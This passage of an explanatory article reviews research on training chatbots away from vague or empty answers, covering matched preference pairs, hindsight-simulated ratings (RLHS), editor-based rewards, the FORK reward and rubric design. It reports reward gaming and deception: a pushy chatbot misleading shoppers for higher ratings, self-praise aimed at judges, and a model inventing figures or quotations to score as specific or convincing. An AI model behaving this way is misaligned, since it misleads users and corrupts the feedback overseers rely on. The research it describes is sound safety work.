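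Scores on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, stayed about the same after the repair. When the researchers trained against vagueness, jargon and length together, scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

The result for vagueness may be narrower than it looks. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing from the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to mark down its broad overviews without getting better at detecting other kinds of vague writing, such as "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence."

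The vague answer also loses in every new pair, so a reward model trained on these pairs has no examples where the less specific answer is better, such as "Nobody knows yet" compared with a confident invention.

Developers could adapt the method to empty language by using pairs like those in the previous section's test set, though this is untested. "The coffee you drink at dusk still burns in you at midnight" would be preferred to both "The silence you drink at dusk still burns in you at midnight" and the plain but trivial "Bad sleep can make you tired." Because both preferred and rejected sentences would include grand language, the reward model could succeed only by responding to what a sentence claims.

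### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Even with better comparisons, raters still judge an answer as soon as they have read it. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), developed by Liang and colleagues, delays the rating until a simulator has shown a simulated customer whether a product has the feature they need.

A small example shows why the delay matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a television has the right screen. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A pushy chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%. After the conversation, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the chatbot highly. An honest chatbot tells the customer about the 30% chance, and the customer buys nothing. Immediate ratings favour the pushy chatbot, but its customers' purchases are worth 0.3 −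 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so ratings given after customers have used their televisions favour the honest one.

The simulator's 30% estimate may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight still helps if the simulator isn't given the conversation, because raising false hopes then can't improve the chatbot's score. With an estimate of 40%, the pushy chatbot would score −0.2 and still lose. It would win if the estimate were 60%, but its sales talk couldn't have caused that error.

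In the simulated shop, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real value of customers' purchases fell below zero. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both. Tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses gave similar results. In the experiment with 200 real people described earlier, the value of their decisions averaged −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight ratings. This was a fairly narrow test, because it covered only ten scenarios and participants chose from a few set questions and got prewritten replies.

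The benefit of training with hindsight extended slightly beyond the shopping task. On a set of hallucination tests, the original Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44, the version trained with hindsight averaged 0.50, and the version trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43. But both the hallucination tests and the shopping task measure false claims rather than empty language.

Hindsight should count against empty answers too, because a user who learns nothing has no reason to do anything differently. But the outcomes of such answers can be harder to simulate. In the shop, the simulator only has to look up a feature in a list. For a question about sleep, it has to predict what a person would do after reading the answer and how well they would sleep. A simulated user might respond to the line about silence by switching off her phone at ten, and the simulator might report that she slept well. The answer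 would get credit for an idea the simulated user had supplied, just as a charitable human reader supplies a meaning. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptable simulations.

### Learning from what editors change

Essays and stories don't lead to a purchase, so developers need another source of feedback. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used edits, with data from 1,282 paragraphs that language models drafted and trained writers improved. The edited version counts as better than the draft, and each version has a quality score from 1 to 10. Because both versions are about the same thing, comparing them isolates the writing better than comparing two unrelated answers.

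They trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets. It averaged 74.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3, 60.5% for a general reward model and 40.9% for GPT-4o.

Some of that lead comes from recognising AI-written text. An AI detector, which doesn't judge quality, scored 65.0%. In one dataset, the better text was nearly always the human one, and both the detector and the new reward model were almost perfect on it. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. The reward model scored only 51.0% on votes from Chatbot Arena, about chance, so the improvements writers make to a paragraph aren't a good guide to what those voters choose.

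Chakrabarty and colleagues then had a language model produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and used the reward model to pick one version of each. Nine experienced writers ranked the chosen edit, a random edit and the original draft from 1 (best) to 3, giving them average ranks of 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26 respectively. Picking the best of 20 edits optimises for the reward much less strongly than training a chatbot on it, so this result doesn't show that the reward would remain reliable in training.

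The reward model had trouble with good prose at first, because it had been trained only on AI drafts and repaired AI drafts. The researchers therefore added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by students and graduates of creative writing programmes, each scored 7.5. After retraining, passages by award-winning authors had a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. The test drew on a dataset that includes the same five authors, which may have helped. Still, a reward model trained against empty prose could have the same problem if its training data contains only bad writing and its repairs, because it would have no examples of difficult writing that deserves a high score.

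The same test suggests that editing can't fully make up for a lack of content. The models' low scores came from short prompts, which averaged 30 words. When the prompt supplied about 180 words of detailed content, the newest models reached a median score of about 7. Rewarding good editing could favour the freshest of 20 versions of the line about silence, but none would contain advice unless an editor had added some.

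### Rewarding only the sentences an answer needs

A rubric can require content directly, but the usual reward counts only how many criteria an answer meets. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on medical questions. GPT-5.4 judged the results, including how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

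| Reward in training | Criteria met | Sentences both needed and correct | Wins against the original | Length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1 |
| Criteria met | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| The same, plus general rules against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Criteria met, combined with needed and correct sentences | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

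Adding a line to the rubric did not solve the problem, as the third row shows. The researchers added a criterion that every part of the answer should be necessary, with "nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". The answers were still three and a half times as long as the original model's and lost nearly every comparison, probably because the rule was one criterion among many, so a chatbot could break it and gain more by covering the others.

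Their own reward, FORK, checks every sentence. Each criterion in the rubric carries one credit, which the sentences that help to meet it share equally. If four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets only a quarter of a credit for it. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Recall, R, is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The simplest version of the reward is

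reward = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the rubric for the question about sleep has three criteria, and an answer meets each with one correct sentence. P and R are both 1, so the reward is 1. If the chatbot adds "True rest begins within", R stays at 1 but P drops to 0.75, and the reward falls to 0.86. A reward that counted only the criteria met would stay at 1 and give the chatbot no reason to leave the line out.

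The original model's answers contained much that the rubrics didn't require. In a sample of 40 answers, FORK's method marked 51% of the sentences as unnecessary, and removing the first 40% barely reduced the number of criteria met.

But the same arithmetic can penalise a useful warning, because FORK treats a caveat that the rubric's writer forgot the same way as padding. If the fourth sentence were "See a doctor if this goes on for more than a month" and the rubric didn't mention doctors, the reward would also fall to 0.86. On ResearchQA, a separate set of science questions, the version of FORK trained for science met 58.9% of the criteria, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary rubric reward. The medical results showed no sign of serious harm. GPT-5.4 rated FORK's answers much safer than the ordinary reward's and about equally complete, though a doctor might have noticed omissions that GPT-5.4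 missed.

### Better criteria, and rules against self-praise

FORK depends on the rubric, and a bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, find that low-quality rubrics written by models actively mislead reward models. Several teams have published advice or prompts for writing and applying criteria:

- *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends giving factual correctness more weight than style and adding negative criteria for common or dangerous errors.
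- *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs its grader to require "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap". Another of its prompts refuses credit for generic reassurance.
- *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work rather than a training method, favours criteria that ask why something is true or what to do about it.

By these standards, "Does the answer explain why late coffee matters?" is a better criterion than "Is the answer thoughtful?"

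*AMARIS* (2026), which revises its rubric during training, takes a riskier approach. When generic answers score highly, its prompt suggests replacing easy criteria with complex stylistic goals, such as "Use Socratic reasoning". A chatbot could satisfy a careless grader by ending each paragraph with a profound-sounding question.

Moonshot AI, a large developer, has used rubrics in a similar way. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how one copy of the company's model, Kimi K2, wrote answers and another compared them in pairs using several rubrics. Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, lists clarity and relevance among the main criteria. A separate set of rules aims to prevent reward hacking and includes rules against self-praise, such as a claim that the answer is thorough. This is sensible, since a judge might take such a claim as evidence. However,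 the rules don't affect empty sentences that contain no praise.

Moonshot also set a length limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it. It kept retraining the judging model on tasks with checkable answers, hoping to improve its judgment on other tasks too. This may make the judge more accurate about facts, but training on mathematics problems, for example, gives it little practice in deciding whether a sentence about the soul makes a claim.

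Kimi K2 had an 85.0% win rate on the creative writing part of Arena Hard. This doesn't show that the rules reduced empty writing, because the score reflects all of K2's training and measures only which answers a judge preferred.

### What could a chatbot lose?

Rewarding a chatbot for being specific can lead it to make things up. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for a precise figure and nothing for a vague statement, but subtracts 3 points if the grader catches an invented figure. If p is the chance of being caught, an invented figure scores 1 − 3p on average, which beats a vague statement whenever the grader catches fewer than a third of the inventions. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method offers little protection against this, because the vague answer loses every new pair and the method doesn't check whether the winner's details are true. Wen and colleagues found that a model replaced vague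 arguments with fabricated quotations when training rewarded it for convincing people.

FORK gives no credit to a sentence with a factual error, which should help if the grader notices the error. The grader's verdicts on correctness had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models, so it would probably miss some errors. Moonshot trained a separate model to find factual claims unsupported by K2's source material, and used it as a reward. This works when there is a document to check against, but a user asking about sleep usually supplies none. *KWBench* also warns against "performative quantification", which seems to mean including numbers for show.

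A reward model trained on comparisons in which grand language always loses may penalise good metaphors along with empty ones. It may also push a chatbot to replace Kant's argument with one that is easier to restate but wrong. Matched pairs and examples of good difficult prose should reduce this risk, but developers would still need to check for damage. They could ask the chatbot for poems, explanations of hard philosophical passages and medical advice before and after the training. Experts who didn't know which version they were reading would then check whether the poems had become flatter, the arguments cruder or the medical warnings fewer.
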